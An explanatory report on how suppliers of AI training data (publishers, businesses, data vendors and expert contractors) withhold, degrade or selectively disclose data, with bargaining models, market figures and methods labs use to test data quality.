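# Withholding and Degrading Training Data: How Suppliers Bargain with AI Labs

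## Who supplies training data and what they can hold back

Training data is the text, code, images, recorded work and human judgment that an AI model learns from. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, get much of it from other people. They copy public websites, license archives from publishers and platforms, collect records of work from businesses, and pay professionals to write and grade material. Many of these suppliers expect the finished model to compete with them. A model trained on a newspaper can answer questions that readers used to bring to the newspaper, and one trained on lawyers' corrections can do some of the work that lawyers bill for. Suppliers who expect this competition may refuse to sell, sell only part of what they have, or sell lower-quality data than they could. People who study the market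 disagree about how much this matters.

### The supply chain

Labs train a model in stages, which draw on different suppliers. In pretraining, the model learns language and general knowledge from very large amounts of text and other data. Post-training later shapes its behaviour with examples to imitate, feedback and graded tasks. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, compares pretraining to reading through a library and post-training to an apprenticeship. It also describes a stage between the two, in which the model studies selected code, mathematics and academic writing more closely.

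Public websites supply data for pretraining, though most of their owners never agreed to it. Crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically, take whatever they can reach. According to 虎嗅网, labs have already used nearly all the good human writing on the open web, which is one reason they now pay for more.

Publishers and platforms license material that crawlers cannot reach or that labs would rather not take without permission, as News Corp did with OpenAI and Reddit with Google. Their archives also go mainly into the earlier stages of training. The company that signs the licence often did not write the material. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) examined 24 major deals and found only seven that paid the original creators. Reddit's users had granted the company rights to their posts through its terms of service, and Reddit later licensed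 those posts. So the intermediary usually decides whether to withhold data, even where the writers have more to fear from the model.

Businesses supply data in several ways, most of them useful for post-training. Staff who use an AI tool leave a record of questions, corrections and finished work, and the toolmaker can train on it if the contract allows. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can turn its users' activity into training tasks, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. Software companies also appear to help labs build practice versions of the companies' products, because a company like Salesforce knows the quirks of its own software best. Some firms could also sell their logs. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes the founder of a profitable app company who asked a friend at the Chinese lab DeepSeek where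 models were heading. The friend told him to stop making products and sell his data. He was tempted by the going price of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour.

Data vendors are firms that commission new data from workers and sell it to labs. The large American ones are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing. They grew by selling ratings of chatbot answers and now also sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. Training then strengthens whatever led to a high score. Labs build some environments themselves to avoid paying the vendor's margin and to keep their priorities secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that the vendors' advantage is that "they have the guys". *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a recent set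 of environments for which Mercor assembled 256 consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers with almost 13 years' experience on average. Each spent five to ten days inventing firms and their internal files.

Expert contractors work under the vendors, and their work matters most where a computer cannot check the answer. A computer can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good, so labs pay professionals to write rubrics, which list the criteria for grading an answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens this to designing the bar exam. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American magazine feature, follows a contractor it calls Katya, who had lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT. Mercor had her install monitoring software and put her in a channel with several hundred others. They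 wrote questions a user might ask, then ideal answers, then the criteria that made those answers ideal, and passed the results to reviewers. Managers referred to the lab only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced its cancellation.

### Three ways of holding back

A supplier is *withholding* when it doesn't supply data that it could. It is *shading* when it meets the letter of an agreement but supplies worse data than it could. *Selective disclosure* means supplying some data and holding back a part chosen for the supplier's own advantage. The examples in this table are invented, but a supplier wouldn't need to be unusually cunning to do any of them.

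| Supplier | Withholding | Shading | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A newspaper turns down a licence for its archive and blocks crawlers. | It delivers the agreed number of articles as poor scans, without dates or corrections. | It licenses routine news and keeps back the investigations that bring in subscribers. |
| Business | An insurer refuses to let a lab train on its claims files. | It agrees to record staff at work, then leaves the recording to trainees and checks nothing. | It shares simple claims and keeps the disputed ones, where its know-how lies. |
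| Expert contractor | A radiologist declines to join a project. | A lawyer pastes together a rubric from a chatbot's output, good enough to pass review. | A tax adviser writes up the textbook method and omits the shortcuts that win clients. |

The last two columns can overlap. If the tax adviser's contract required her to share everything she knows, her omission also counts as shading.

Withholding by businesses is fairly easy to document. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a TechCrunch article from autumn 2025, reports that companies decline to give labs data that would automate large parts of their own business, and that labs respond by hiring people who used to work there. Mercor profits from this workaround and so has a strong reason to advertise it, but the companies' motive is plausible. 虎嗅网 describes a case of shading in which a five-million-yuan order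 passed down a chain of subcontractors until the price per item was between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Workers labelled the first 5 percent carefully and padded the other 95 percent, presumably because buyers check the first batch most closely. The motive was profit margin, which would have applied even if nobody in the chain feared competition from the model. Selective disclosure is the hardest to detect, because a buyer would have to know what the supplier still has.

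Bad or missing data can also have innocent causes. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that suppliers use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. That sounds more like haste or lack of skill than deliberate withholding. The law can also force a supplier to refuse a sale. Dagher describes a US Justice Department programme that bars brokers from selling Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to Chinese companies at any price.

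One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would change the supplier's behaviour. A higher price or a believable promise not to compete should persuade a supplier who is holding back for advantage. Clearer instructions and more time should fix an honest mistake. None of these would free a firm to sell data that the law forbids it to sell. In practice, suppliers' motives are mixed, and a company that would have refused anyway may cite privacy law as a convenient reason.

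### Some economics

An *outside option* is what a party gets if a negotiation fails. Suppose a publisher expects to lose $10 million in business if it licenses its archive, and nothing if it refuses. It will not license the archive for less than that. If the lab can get nearly equivalent text elsewhere for $6 million, no price suits both. If the substitute would cost the lab $15 million, and the archive is worth at least that much to it, any price between $10 million and $15 million leaves both sides better off than no deal.

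This result depends heavily on the assumption that refusing costs nothing. Suppose the publisher refuses, but the lab buys the substitute and trains a model about as good, and the publisher still loses $9 million of business. Refusing has then saved it only $1 million, so it should accept any price above that. The lowest price a supplier should take is the loss it suffers if it sells minus the loss it suffers if it refuses. Much of the disagreement about suppliers' bargaining power is about how much they lose by refusing.

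Suppliers have very different alternatives to selling to AI labs. Katya was out of work and saving for a deposit on a flat when Mercor offered her another project one Sunday evening, and she took it, with an induction call 45 minutes after signing. A large company can use its data itself. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) argues that businesses can take a capable open model and train it further on their own work for a fraction of what a frontier lab spends. Foody runs Mercor, which sells help with this, but if he is even partly right, companies have a reason to keep their data besides denying it to others.

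*Hidden quality* means that one side knows more about the goods than the other. The problem is unusually bad with data because a buyer who inspects a dataset closely enough to judge it could also copy it, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. A buyer who cannot tell good data from bad will offer a price suited to the average, and the holders of the best data have the least reason to sell at that price, a problem economists call adverse selection. Labs can partly address this with an ablation test, in which they train a model with and without one vendor's data to see whether the data improves it. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese labs now test each vendor this way and permanently drop those whose data fails. However, a lab can run the test only after it has the data, so sellers of good data still have reason to worry about copying.

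With *hidden effort*, the buyer cannot see how hard the seller tried. The problem arises after the contract is agreed, mostly with work made to order, because an archive already exists, whereas a rubric's quality depends on how carefully someone writes it. One researcher asked Barber and Denain about the contractors who are supposed to improve large language models (LLMs): "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Katya's monitoring software is one answer, but it records hours and screens, which don't show whether a lawyer has left out her best argument.

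Data is *nonrival*, meaning that many buyers can use it at once. A publisher can license the same archive to five labs and still have it, which makes selling attractive. Nonrivalry also makes a sale hard to undo, since the seller cannot easily retrieve a copy, and it weakens any refusal that depends on others refusing too, since one willing seller of similar material can supply every lab. Labs do, however, pay extra for exclusive access. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

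### The size of the trade

Public figures for labs' total spending on human-made data are imprecise. Dagher says only that it is "billions" a year, and cites an industry count in which four American firms hold over 75 percent of the market. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year.

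Figures for individual vendors are firmer. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from makers of foundation models, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. By July its chief executive was claiming revenue of $2 billion a year. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, was making nearly $1 billion a year from AI training by the spring, up from $550 million in January, The Information reported. These figures are gross, and Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* puts the contractors' share of Mercor's billings at 60 to 70 percent. The sums are still small next to spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing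 in 2026 alone.

Headcounts vary widely depending on what a company counts. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network, and Scale AI advertises over 700,000 graduates. Far fewer are working at any given time. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. That is about $1.5 billion a year, slightly more than the contractors' share of a $2 billion business, so the figures roughly agree. The average is around $130 per contractor per day, which is an hour or two of work at the rates vendors advertise for specialists.

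Those rates vary too widely for an average to be useful. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The copywriting job that first attracted Katya offered $45 and up. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks vendors' public job boards, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median ranged from $24 at the lowest-paying platform to $300 at Surge AI. These are all advertised rates, and a contractor whose project ends after two days earns much less over a month than the advertisement suggests.

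### Three views of the problem

One view is that suppliers have good reason to hold back because the model will compete with them, so labs get less data than they could use and worse data than they pay for. A second view is that labs have more bargaining power because they can replace almost any single supplier, so a refusal mostly hurts the supplier who refuses. A third view is that valuable data stays unsold mainly because sharing it is unsafe, and that holders would sell if they were confident that nobody would leak it, copy it or use it beyond the agreed terms.

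The disagreement is largely about facts. It concerns how much of a supplier's loss its own refusal would prevent, how quickly a lab can find or make a substitute and how much worse that substitute would be, and whether a buyer can detect deliberately degraded data before paying for it and training on it. It also concerns whether a hospital or a bank would sell its data if it had complete protection against leaks and misuse, or would still refuse because of what the model might do to its business.

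## The view that suppliers have good reason to hold back

An employee whose computer records her work is helping to build a tool that her employer could later use in her place. If she understands this, she has a reason to show less of what she knows. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models when that reason is strong enough to act on, and is the most careful version of the case that suppliers gain by holding back. The paper is about employees, but much of its reasoning also applies to businesses, and some of it to contractors. The argument remains in the revised version dated 30 March 2026, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes in *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The summary describes such withholding as individually rational but collectively costly.

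### An employee who teaches her replacement

The economists model one firm and several workers over two periods. In each period, the firm agrees a wage with each worker, who then chooses how much knowledge to put into the job. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI on the knowledge the workers revealed. When they bargain again, the firm can fall back on that AI if a worker walks away.

Two obstacles stop the parties from agreeing on a fair price for the knowledge. The firm doesn't know what a worker knows until she has shown it, so it cannot offer a wage that depends on how much she shows. Neither side can commit in the first period to a wage in the second, either. A firm that promised to pay her well later would still be free to bargain hard once it had the AI.

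Suppose a worker's knowledge yields $10,000 in each of two periods. She can hide it at no cost, and an AI trained on her work can reproduce 80 percent of what she reveals. She and the firm split the gains from working together equally. Without an AI, they produce $10,000 a period together and nothing apart, so each gets $5,000 a period.

Now suppose the firm trains an AI without her knowledge. She works as before, and each side gets 5 in the first period. In the second period, the firm could get 8 from the AI without her. Hiring her raises output to 10, and they split the gain of 2 equally. Her wage falls from 5 to 1, while the firm gets 9.

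If she does know, she considers the second period when she decides what to reveal. The firm has already fixed her first wage by then, so revealing earns her nothing more and would cost her 4 in the second period. She therefore reveals nothing. The firm expects this and pays her nothing, because there will be no output to share. In the second period the AI has learned nothing and she has no future wage to protect, so they go back to 5 each.

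| Case | Worker, first period | Firm, first period | Worker, second period | Firm, second period | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| AI, worker unaware | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| AI, worker aware | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With an aware worker, both sides end up with half of what they would have had if nobody had invented the AI. The whole loss comes in the first period, when 10 of output is lost and never made up. The firm would therefore gain by promising never to train on her records, if it could make her believe the promise. The AI adds nothing to output in the unaware case either. The worker still does the job in the second period because she does it better, and the firm uses the AI only as a threat, which moves 4 from her to the firm.

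Hiding knowledge usually takes some effort and risk. In the general version, the worker's second wage is γ(θ − α), or zero if the AI outperforms her, where θ is what she can produce, α is what the AI can produce, and γ is her share of the gain from a deal. In the example this comes to 0.5 × (10 − 0.8*k*), where *k* is the knowledge she revealed, so each unit she reveals lowers her second wage by 0.4 and revealing everything lowers it by 4. If the effort and risk of hiding outweigh that loss of 4, she reveals everything. The threshold rises if the second period stands for the rest of a career. If she gives the future twice the weight of the present, the loss counts as 8, and she will hide her knowledge as long as the effort and risk amount to less than that.

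Cullen and colleagues prove that the firm and every worker lose if withholding is free, workers can withhold everything, every contribution improves the AI, the AI never outperforms a worker, and each side has some bargaining power. These conditions are demanding. If the AI would outperform some workers, it raises output as well as shifting bargaining power, and the firm may gain even if some workers withhold.

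More questionably, the model treats work and knowledge as the same thing. A worker's output equals what she reveals, so hiding everything means producing nothing. But the economists' own examples of hiding include skipping documentation, moving conversations off company platforms and disguising prompts, and someone who does all of these in a real job can still get a fair amount done. If the worker in the example could do her whole job off the record, first-period output would stay at 10, and each side would finish with 10, as in the world without AI. The firm would lose only the benefit of the AI.

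In some jobs, however, it is hard to do the work without showing how. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support worker who rejects an AI assistant's answer and writes in an exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both versions. After a quality team approves hers as an example for others, the pair becomes training data, and the next assistant learns from her judgment even if she has left. To hide that judgment, she would have to let the bad answer stand or stop using the assistant, and her employer may have organised the whole job around the assistant.

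Ekelhart and colleagues also cite a real rollout, in which more than 5,000 support workers received an assistant trained on the conversations of successful coworkers. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. This is good evidence that an AI can transfer skill from strong workers to weak ones, but it doesn't establish that the strong workers then lost bargaining power, the loss that would give them a motive to hide their skills.

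Workers also cannot withhold knowledge that is already recorded. Cullen and colleagues mention a clinical AI trained on ten years of notes by doctors and nurses at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Staff there could write less detailed notes in future, at some risk to their patients, but they could not take back the old ones. And workers have no reason to withhold anything until they know what the records are for, though the same economists' survey experiments suggest that people become less willing to share once they are told.

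### Businesses that reveal their methods by using AI

A company that uses a lab's AI is in a similar position to the worker, except that it pays the lab instead of being paid by it. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, is named after the outcome such a company should fear. In that outcome, the lab learns the customer's business from its prompts, files and habits of use, then releases a product that competes with the customer.

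Proponents of this view argue that labs have a strong incentive to use their customers' information. Investors have valued the labs on the assumption of very fast growth, which will require new data, better models and new markets, and customers' information could help with all three. Software, law and finance look most exposed, because people in those industries put the substance of their product into the prompt: source code, a legal strategy, a view on an investment. If hundreds of a company's employees use the same AI, their combined prompts could also reveal more about the company than any one of them knows.

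A lab with enough market power could do this openly, by requiring looser data terms for access to its best model. It could also do it covertly, by breaking its contracts or exploiting gaps in them. For now it would have to store the data until its next training run. Dinneen and Vagle expect that continual learning, in which a model updates directly from its interactions with users, would remove that need and make misuse harder to detect.

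They also admit that it is unclear whether, or how far, any lab is doing this. Their best precedent comes from another industry. European regulators investigated Amazon for allegedly using private data from independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own competing retail business, and Amazon voluntarily committed to stop. The case makes the fear reasonable, but it is not evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

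OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to train on customers' content. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars it from using that content to "develop or improve the Services" unless the customer agrees, and OpenAI also says on a privacy page updated in January 2026 that it does not train on business customers' data by default. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of an archive of companies' terms, reproduces Anthropic's equivalent term from June 2025, under which the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". A customer who believes these promises has little reason to hold anything back from the labs' tools.

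Dinneen and Vagle think the promises have gaps. Only the lab knows what it trained on, so a customer could rarely prove a breach. Both contracts define customer content as inputs and outputs, which may leave out metadata, patterns of behaviour, and summaries that a lab generates from customers' conversations but never shows them. A ban on training models may not cover other uses, such as turning customers' tasks into tests for the next model. Labs can usually amend their terms without asking customers. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic's leading model, Fable 5, was not available to organisations that had opted for zero data retention. Anthropic said it needed to keep the data for safety work and did not train on it. Even terms without these gaps would not deter a lab that expected to gain more from a breach than it would pay in damages.

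They criticise OpenAI's wording too harshly on one point. The clause they object to also limits the company to using customer content as necessary to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. That is close to the closed list of permitted uses that they recommend, and building a test to improve a future model would not obviously fit any item on it. Their complaint about what counts as customer content still stands, as does the problem of detection. Information can also leak through workers' personal accounts. OpenAI's commitment covers its business, education and healthcare products and its interface for developers, but 60 percent of the workers whom Cullen and colleagues surveyed had work-relevant information in the prompt history of a personal AI account.

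A lab that promises not to train on a customer's data can still enter that customer's market. The labs have protected themselves better against competition. An archived version of Anthropic's customer terms forbids customers from using the service to build a competing product or train a competing AI without approval.

Whether a business should hold back data depends on how likely it thinks misuse is and what it would give up by holding back. Suppose a maker of legal software earns $50 million a year and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a lab will use its prompts to build a rival that takes 40 percent of that. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If the AI tools save the company $3 million, it should keep using them, though it might sensibly keep its most valuable methods out of the prompts. If a lab instead offers to buy the company's internal records, only the sale price offsets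 the risk. That risk would be much higher than 5 percent, because the lab would be buying the records to train on them. A company can therefore use a lab's tools every day and refuse to sell the lab its data without being inconsistent.

The company should count only the loss that sharing its own data would cause. Dinneen and Vagle note that OpenAI has already displaced startups by adding features to ChatGPT. If a lab can copy a product just by looking at it, the startup gains nothing by hiding its prompts. Only knowledge that outsiders can't see is worth guarding, and some of that may be safe anyway. Dinneen and Vagle acknowledge that a lab might be unable to reconstruct a company's tacit knowledge from its prompts, that customers can turn to private clouds or open models, and that competition may leave no lab strong enough to dictate terms.

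### Feeling short-changed

The worker in the two-period model holds back to protect her next wage. People also do worse work because they feel badly treated, and Hart and Moore (2008) built a theory of contracts on that observation in *Contracts as Reference Points*. They distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which a court cannot. For example, a judge can establish whether a wedding caterer served food but not whether the cake was any good. Hart and Moore use the term "shading" for holding back some of the performance that only the spirit of the contract requires.

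Hart and Moore assume that doing a job well costs a person about the same as doing it adequately, so people will do it well if they feel they are getting what they are entitled to. Each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows and resents getting less. A party who gets less does damage to the other side equal to θ times the shortfall, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures both the wish and the ability to retaliate.

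Suppose a data vendor hires a lawyer on terms that let it set her pay between $60 and $100 an hour as the project goes on, and it then pays $60. She feels entitled to $100. If θ is 0.5, her shading costs the vendor $20 an hour. If the vendor had fixed the rate at $60 from the start, when she could see that other vendors paid about the same, she would have had nothing to resent and would have done the job properly. In this theory, shading comes from leaving the pay open and settling it later. Low pay doesn't cause it, provided that the parties agreed on the pay in a competitive market.

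Expert contractors' pay is often volatile in this way. A vendor that can change rates between batches, or cut hours when a lab loses interest, gives its contractors many reasons to feel short-changed. Cancellations fit Hart and Moore's theory less well, because they assume that people can't shade on work that never happens. Katya, the contractor whose project stopped after two days, could have taken out her annoyance only on a later job.

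The theory offers less support for the idea that contractors shade because they have no share in the finished model. Their contracts never allowed for a share, so under Hart and Moore's main assumption they would not feel entitled to one. Hart and Moore do allow for comparisons outside the contract, as when an employee on a fair wage sees someone no better hired later at a higher wage. But in their formula, a seller feels entitled to more than the contract allows only if every comparable price is higher. A lawyer on $60 would be content as long as at least one similar lawyer earned $60 or less. Real lawyers may be harder to satisfy, especially when advertised rates for professional work differ so widely between platforms. Hart and Moore call this part of their analysis preliminary and speculative, and say no single experiment supports their assumptions about behaviour.

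Many contractors don't seem to feel short-changed. Mercor contractors who spoke to Advisor Perspectives called the pay excellent, even though they were training a possible replacement. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour on its website in January, but the advertised rates started at $10, for bilingual experts. Resentment may well be concentrated among the lowest-paid contractors.

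A contractor can also do bad work without resenting anyone. A careful rubric can take hours longer to write than a careless one, so a contractor on a fixed fee gains by being careless. Hart and Moore rule this out by assuming that good work takes no more effort than adequate work, which is reasonable for a caterer's friendliness but much less so for a list of forty grading criteria.

### One contractor and a whole profession

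An employee hides her knowledge because she will have to bargain with the same firm again. A contractor hired for one project has no later wage to protect, so the two-period model predicts that he will reveal everything. Some contractors do come back for more work, and they have reasons both to share and to hold back, because good work brings more invitations but they will get fewer once the AI has learned to write its own rubrics.

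A one-off contractor still has a profession to protect. A tax adviser who shows an AI how to handle difficult returns may later lose clients to it, and so may every other tax adviser. But this gives him only a weak motive to hold back, because he bears so little of the harm himself. Suppose there are 10,000 advisers, and twenty hours of his candid work would cost the profession $1 million over the coming years. His own share of that loss is $100, and at Mercor's claimed average rate he earns $1,720 for the work. Taking the job therefore leaves him $1,620 better off and his colleagues $999,900 worse off.

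He could take the job and shade the quality of his work, keeping the fee and protecting his $100, but a reviewer might notice. If shading adds even a 10 percent chance of losing another project of the same size, it costs him $172 on average, more than the $100 it protects.

Economists call this a free-rider problem, because everyone in the profession would benefit from restraint but each member does better by leaving it to the others. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that professionals were less willing to let AI reuse their expertise than to let human colleagues do so, partly because they feared being replaced. They describe knowledge sharing inside a company as a similar dilemma, in which the group does best if everyone shares but an individual may not benefit from sharing. In a profession that AI threatens, the group may do best if everyone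 withholds their knowledge, even though withholding it doesn't benefit the individual.

Silence can be even harder to keep up when colleagues reveal what they know. Cullen and colleagues assume that workers' knowledge overlaps, so the more an AI has learned from one worker, the less it gains from the next. Suppose two equally skilled advisers work for the firm in the earlier example, and the AI can do 80 percent of what the more forthcoming one reveals. If one has revealed everything, the AI can already produce 8, so the other protects nothing by hiding and will stop if it takes any effort. If neither has revealed anything, each still has a reason to stay quiet, as long as hiding takes effort worth less than 4. Silence might therefore last among a few people who trust each other, but probably not among Mercor's 30,000 contractors, since one colleague who reveals everything is enough to end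 it.

The motive to hold back is stronger for people with rare knowledge. If only 50 people practise a specialty and together they stand to lose $1 million, each stands to lose an average of $20,000, far more than the fee for a short project. The motive is also stronger for people whose best methods are private. An adviser with a shortcut that wins him clients, for example, would bear most of the loss from sharing it himself. A lab may still be able to buy such knowledge. Cullen and colleagues point out that where people can't easily hide what they know, a firm might pay one exceptional worker a first wage that more than makes up for her later loss, because her knowledge would raise the output of many others. Some of the highest rates for expert contractors may be this kind of advance compensation.

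Professions can also try to overcome the problem by acting together. In 2023 the American screen actors' union won contract terms that stop studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that researchers, journalists and creative workers form joint ventures across their industries to negotiate with AI companies. The economists who built the two-period model favour collective ownership of work data for a similar reason. Expert contractors would find it hard to act together because they work from home under strict non-disclosure agreements, often without knowing which lab will get the result, and those who would refuse on principle never join the project.

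A large publisher or bank has much less of a free-rider problem, because it would bear much of the harm its data could do to its industry. If a lab's use of its archive would cost the industry $10 million and the company has 40 percent of the market, its share of the loss is about $4 million, which is enough to make it refuse a low offer. This holds only if the lab couldn't do the same damage with someone else's data.

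## The view that AI labs hold the stronger bargaining position

If a supplier refuses to sell, a lab can often use someone else's data to train a competing model that does the supplier the same damage. The supplier then loses the fee and faces the competing model anyway. People who think labs have the upper hand start from this point, and add that a lab may know better than the owner what a dataset is worth, so it can buy good data cheaply from suppliers who agree to sell.

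### When the buyer knows more than the seller

An AI lab may know more about a dataset's value than the owner does. The owner knows where the data came from and how carefully people made it, but may not know how much it would improve an AI model. A lab can train a small model on a sample and measure the improvement. In most markets with hidden quality, the seller knows more than the buyer. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) builds a theory of the data market in which the buyer knows more.

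In the simplest version, every dataset is either good or poor, and the lab learns which by testing it. The owner gets only a hint, which is sometimes wrong. She uses it to work out the chance that her data is good, then asks for the data's expected value. If μ is the share of datasets that are good and γ is the chance that a hint is right, an owner with an encouraging hint should put the probability that her data is good at γμ / (γμ + (1 − γ)(1 − μ)).

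Suppose good data is worth 100 to the lab and poor data 20, half of all datasets are good, and each owner gets a hint about her data's quality that is right 70 percent of the time. A hopeful owner, whose hint is favorable, has a 70 percent chance of holding good data, so she asks for 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. A doubtful owner, whose hint is unfavorable, has a 30 percent chance and asks for 44. The lab knows which datasets are good and buys only those.

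| Dataset | Owner's hint | Asking price | Lab's gain if it buys | Expected number among ten sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Hopeful | 76 | 24 | 3.5 |
| Good | Doubtful | 44 | 56 | 1.5 |
| Poor | Hopeful | 76 | −56 | 1.5 |
| Poor | Doubtful | 44 | −24 | 3.5 |

A lab that couldn't test the datasets would gain nothing on average, because the ten owners together ask 600 for data worth 600. By testing, it can expect to buy five good datasets worth 500 for 332, a gain of 168. Half of that gain comes from good datasets offered at the low price, which He and colleagues call hidden gems. There are 1.5 of these on average. A lab that wanted only one dataset would have an 80 percent chance of finding at least one hidden gem among the ten.

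Better-informed owners would keep more of the value. If hints were right 90 percent of the time, owners would ask for 92 or 28, and the lab's expected gain from ten sellers would fall from 168 to 72.

In these examples, the power to set prices matters more than superior knowledge. The owners of good data still collect two-thirds of its value in the original example, because they set the prices. They get far less when the lab sets the prices. If the lab makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to one owner, it offers only what it costs her to prepare and hand over the data. If that cost is 4, she gets 4 for data worth 100. The lab offers 4 for poor data too, so she cannot tell from the price whether her data is good, and she would gain nothing by refusing.

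The theory leaves out the fear of competition that makes suppliers withhold data. Suppose selling would also cost the owner 50 in lost business. She would then turn down anything below 54, and an owner unsure whether her data is good would ask for at least that much. The lab would still gain up to 46 on good data, but it would never pay 54 for data worth 20, so the owner could infer from any offer of at least 54 that her data is good.

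It also has only one lab buying. If two labs tested the same good dataset and each wanted exclusive use of it, they would bid the price up towards 100, regardless of what the owner believed. An owner who sells at 44 to a buyer known to be choosy also learns something about her data that she can use in the next negotiation. The lab's advantage should therefore be greatest in one-off sales by small owners who don't share information with each other, and smallest with a publisher that renews its licence every few years and talks to several labs.

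Testing also creates the verification paradox, in which a lab that already has a full copy of the data has less reason to pay for it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes an extreme case. Meta at first wanted to license books for its Llama models, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Only one publisher proposed a price, and publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights, which belonged to individual authors. In October 2022, Meta downloaded LibGen, a huge online library of pirated books, to find out whether training on them was worthwhile. If it was, Meta planned to license them or similar works. The following spring, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies instead. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen contained most of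 what certain publishers offered.

Piracy gave Meta a very cheap but legally risky outside option. When thirteen authors sued, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. But he also wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

### How cheaply a lab can test data

The lab's advantage in this theory depends on the assumption that it can measure quality cheaply. In the example, checking one dataset is worth 16.8 to the lab whether the owner is doubtful (a 30 percent chance of gaining 56) or hopeful (a 70 percent chance of gaining 24). If a check costs more than that, the lab is better off skipping it. A lab that wants only one dataset gains even less from further checks. With doubtful owners, a second check is worth only 11.8, because the lab may already have found what it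 needs with the first.

Labs can probably check the large collections of text they use in pretraining at an acceptable cost. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at frontier companies routinely compare datasets by training small models on them. These comparisons can be unreliable. In one test, a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training, reversed the ranking of two versions of the same web dataset. Training the small models at a very low learning rate largely fixed this. Across 23 datasets, the rankings from a model with 125 million parameters then had a correlation above 0.95 with those from carefully tuned models eight times as large.

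Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a test that takes even less computing. They took tiny models that other researchers had already trained on each of 25 text collections and ran them on worked solutions to problems. At each word, they checked whether the next word was among the model's five most likely predictions. This test put over 85 percent of pairs of collections in the right order, using about one hundred-thousandth of the computing that the full-sized model needed. Scoring small models on the final exam questions took roughly 10,000 times as much computing as this test to match its accuracy.

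However, the full-sized model had only a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the exams were multiple choice. Patel and colleagues have not shown that their method can pick the best training data for hard reasoning, open-ended writing or work as an agent. *Signal and Noise*, a 2025 paper on evaluating language models, points out that models do no better than chance on some tests until they have had a great deal of training. A small model therefore can't show whether a dataset helps with an ability that small models lack.

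The measured value of a dataset also depends on the test. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* disputes an estimate that a pirated collection of books raised some models' performance by 21 to 23 percent, partly because the estimate defined performance narrowly, as the ability to fill in names missing from passages in the books. If a publisher's books mainly help a model answer questions about those books, they would look valuable on that test but nearly worthless on a general one.

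Expert work is much harder to check cheaply. Suppose a good batch of rubrics is worth $1,000 to a lab and a poor one $200, with the same odds and hints as before. A check is then worth $168, but two hours of a second expert's time would cost $172 at $86 an hour, the average rate Mercor has claimed. Labs have cheaper checks, such as tasks with known answers, but these work badly where experts can reasonably disagree. An expert also knows how hard she tried, so she is rarely the uninformed seller described in the theory.

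Business records fall in between. A company may not know how much its claims files would improve a model, but a lab can find out only if the company shares a sample and the lab has a good test of claims handling. Even then, a training run can't measure the value of records the supplier withholds, such as an insurer's disputed claims.

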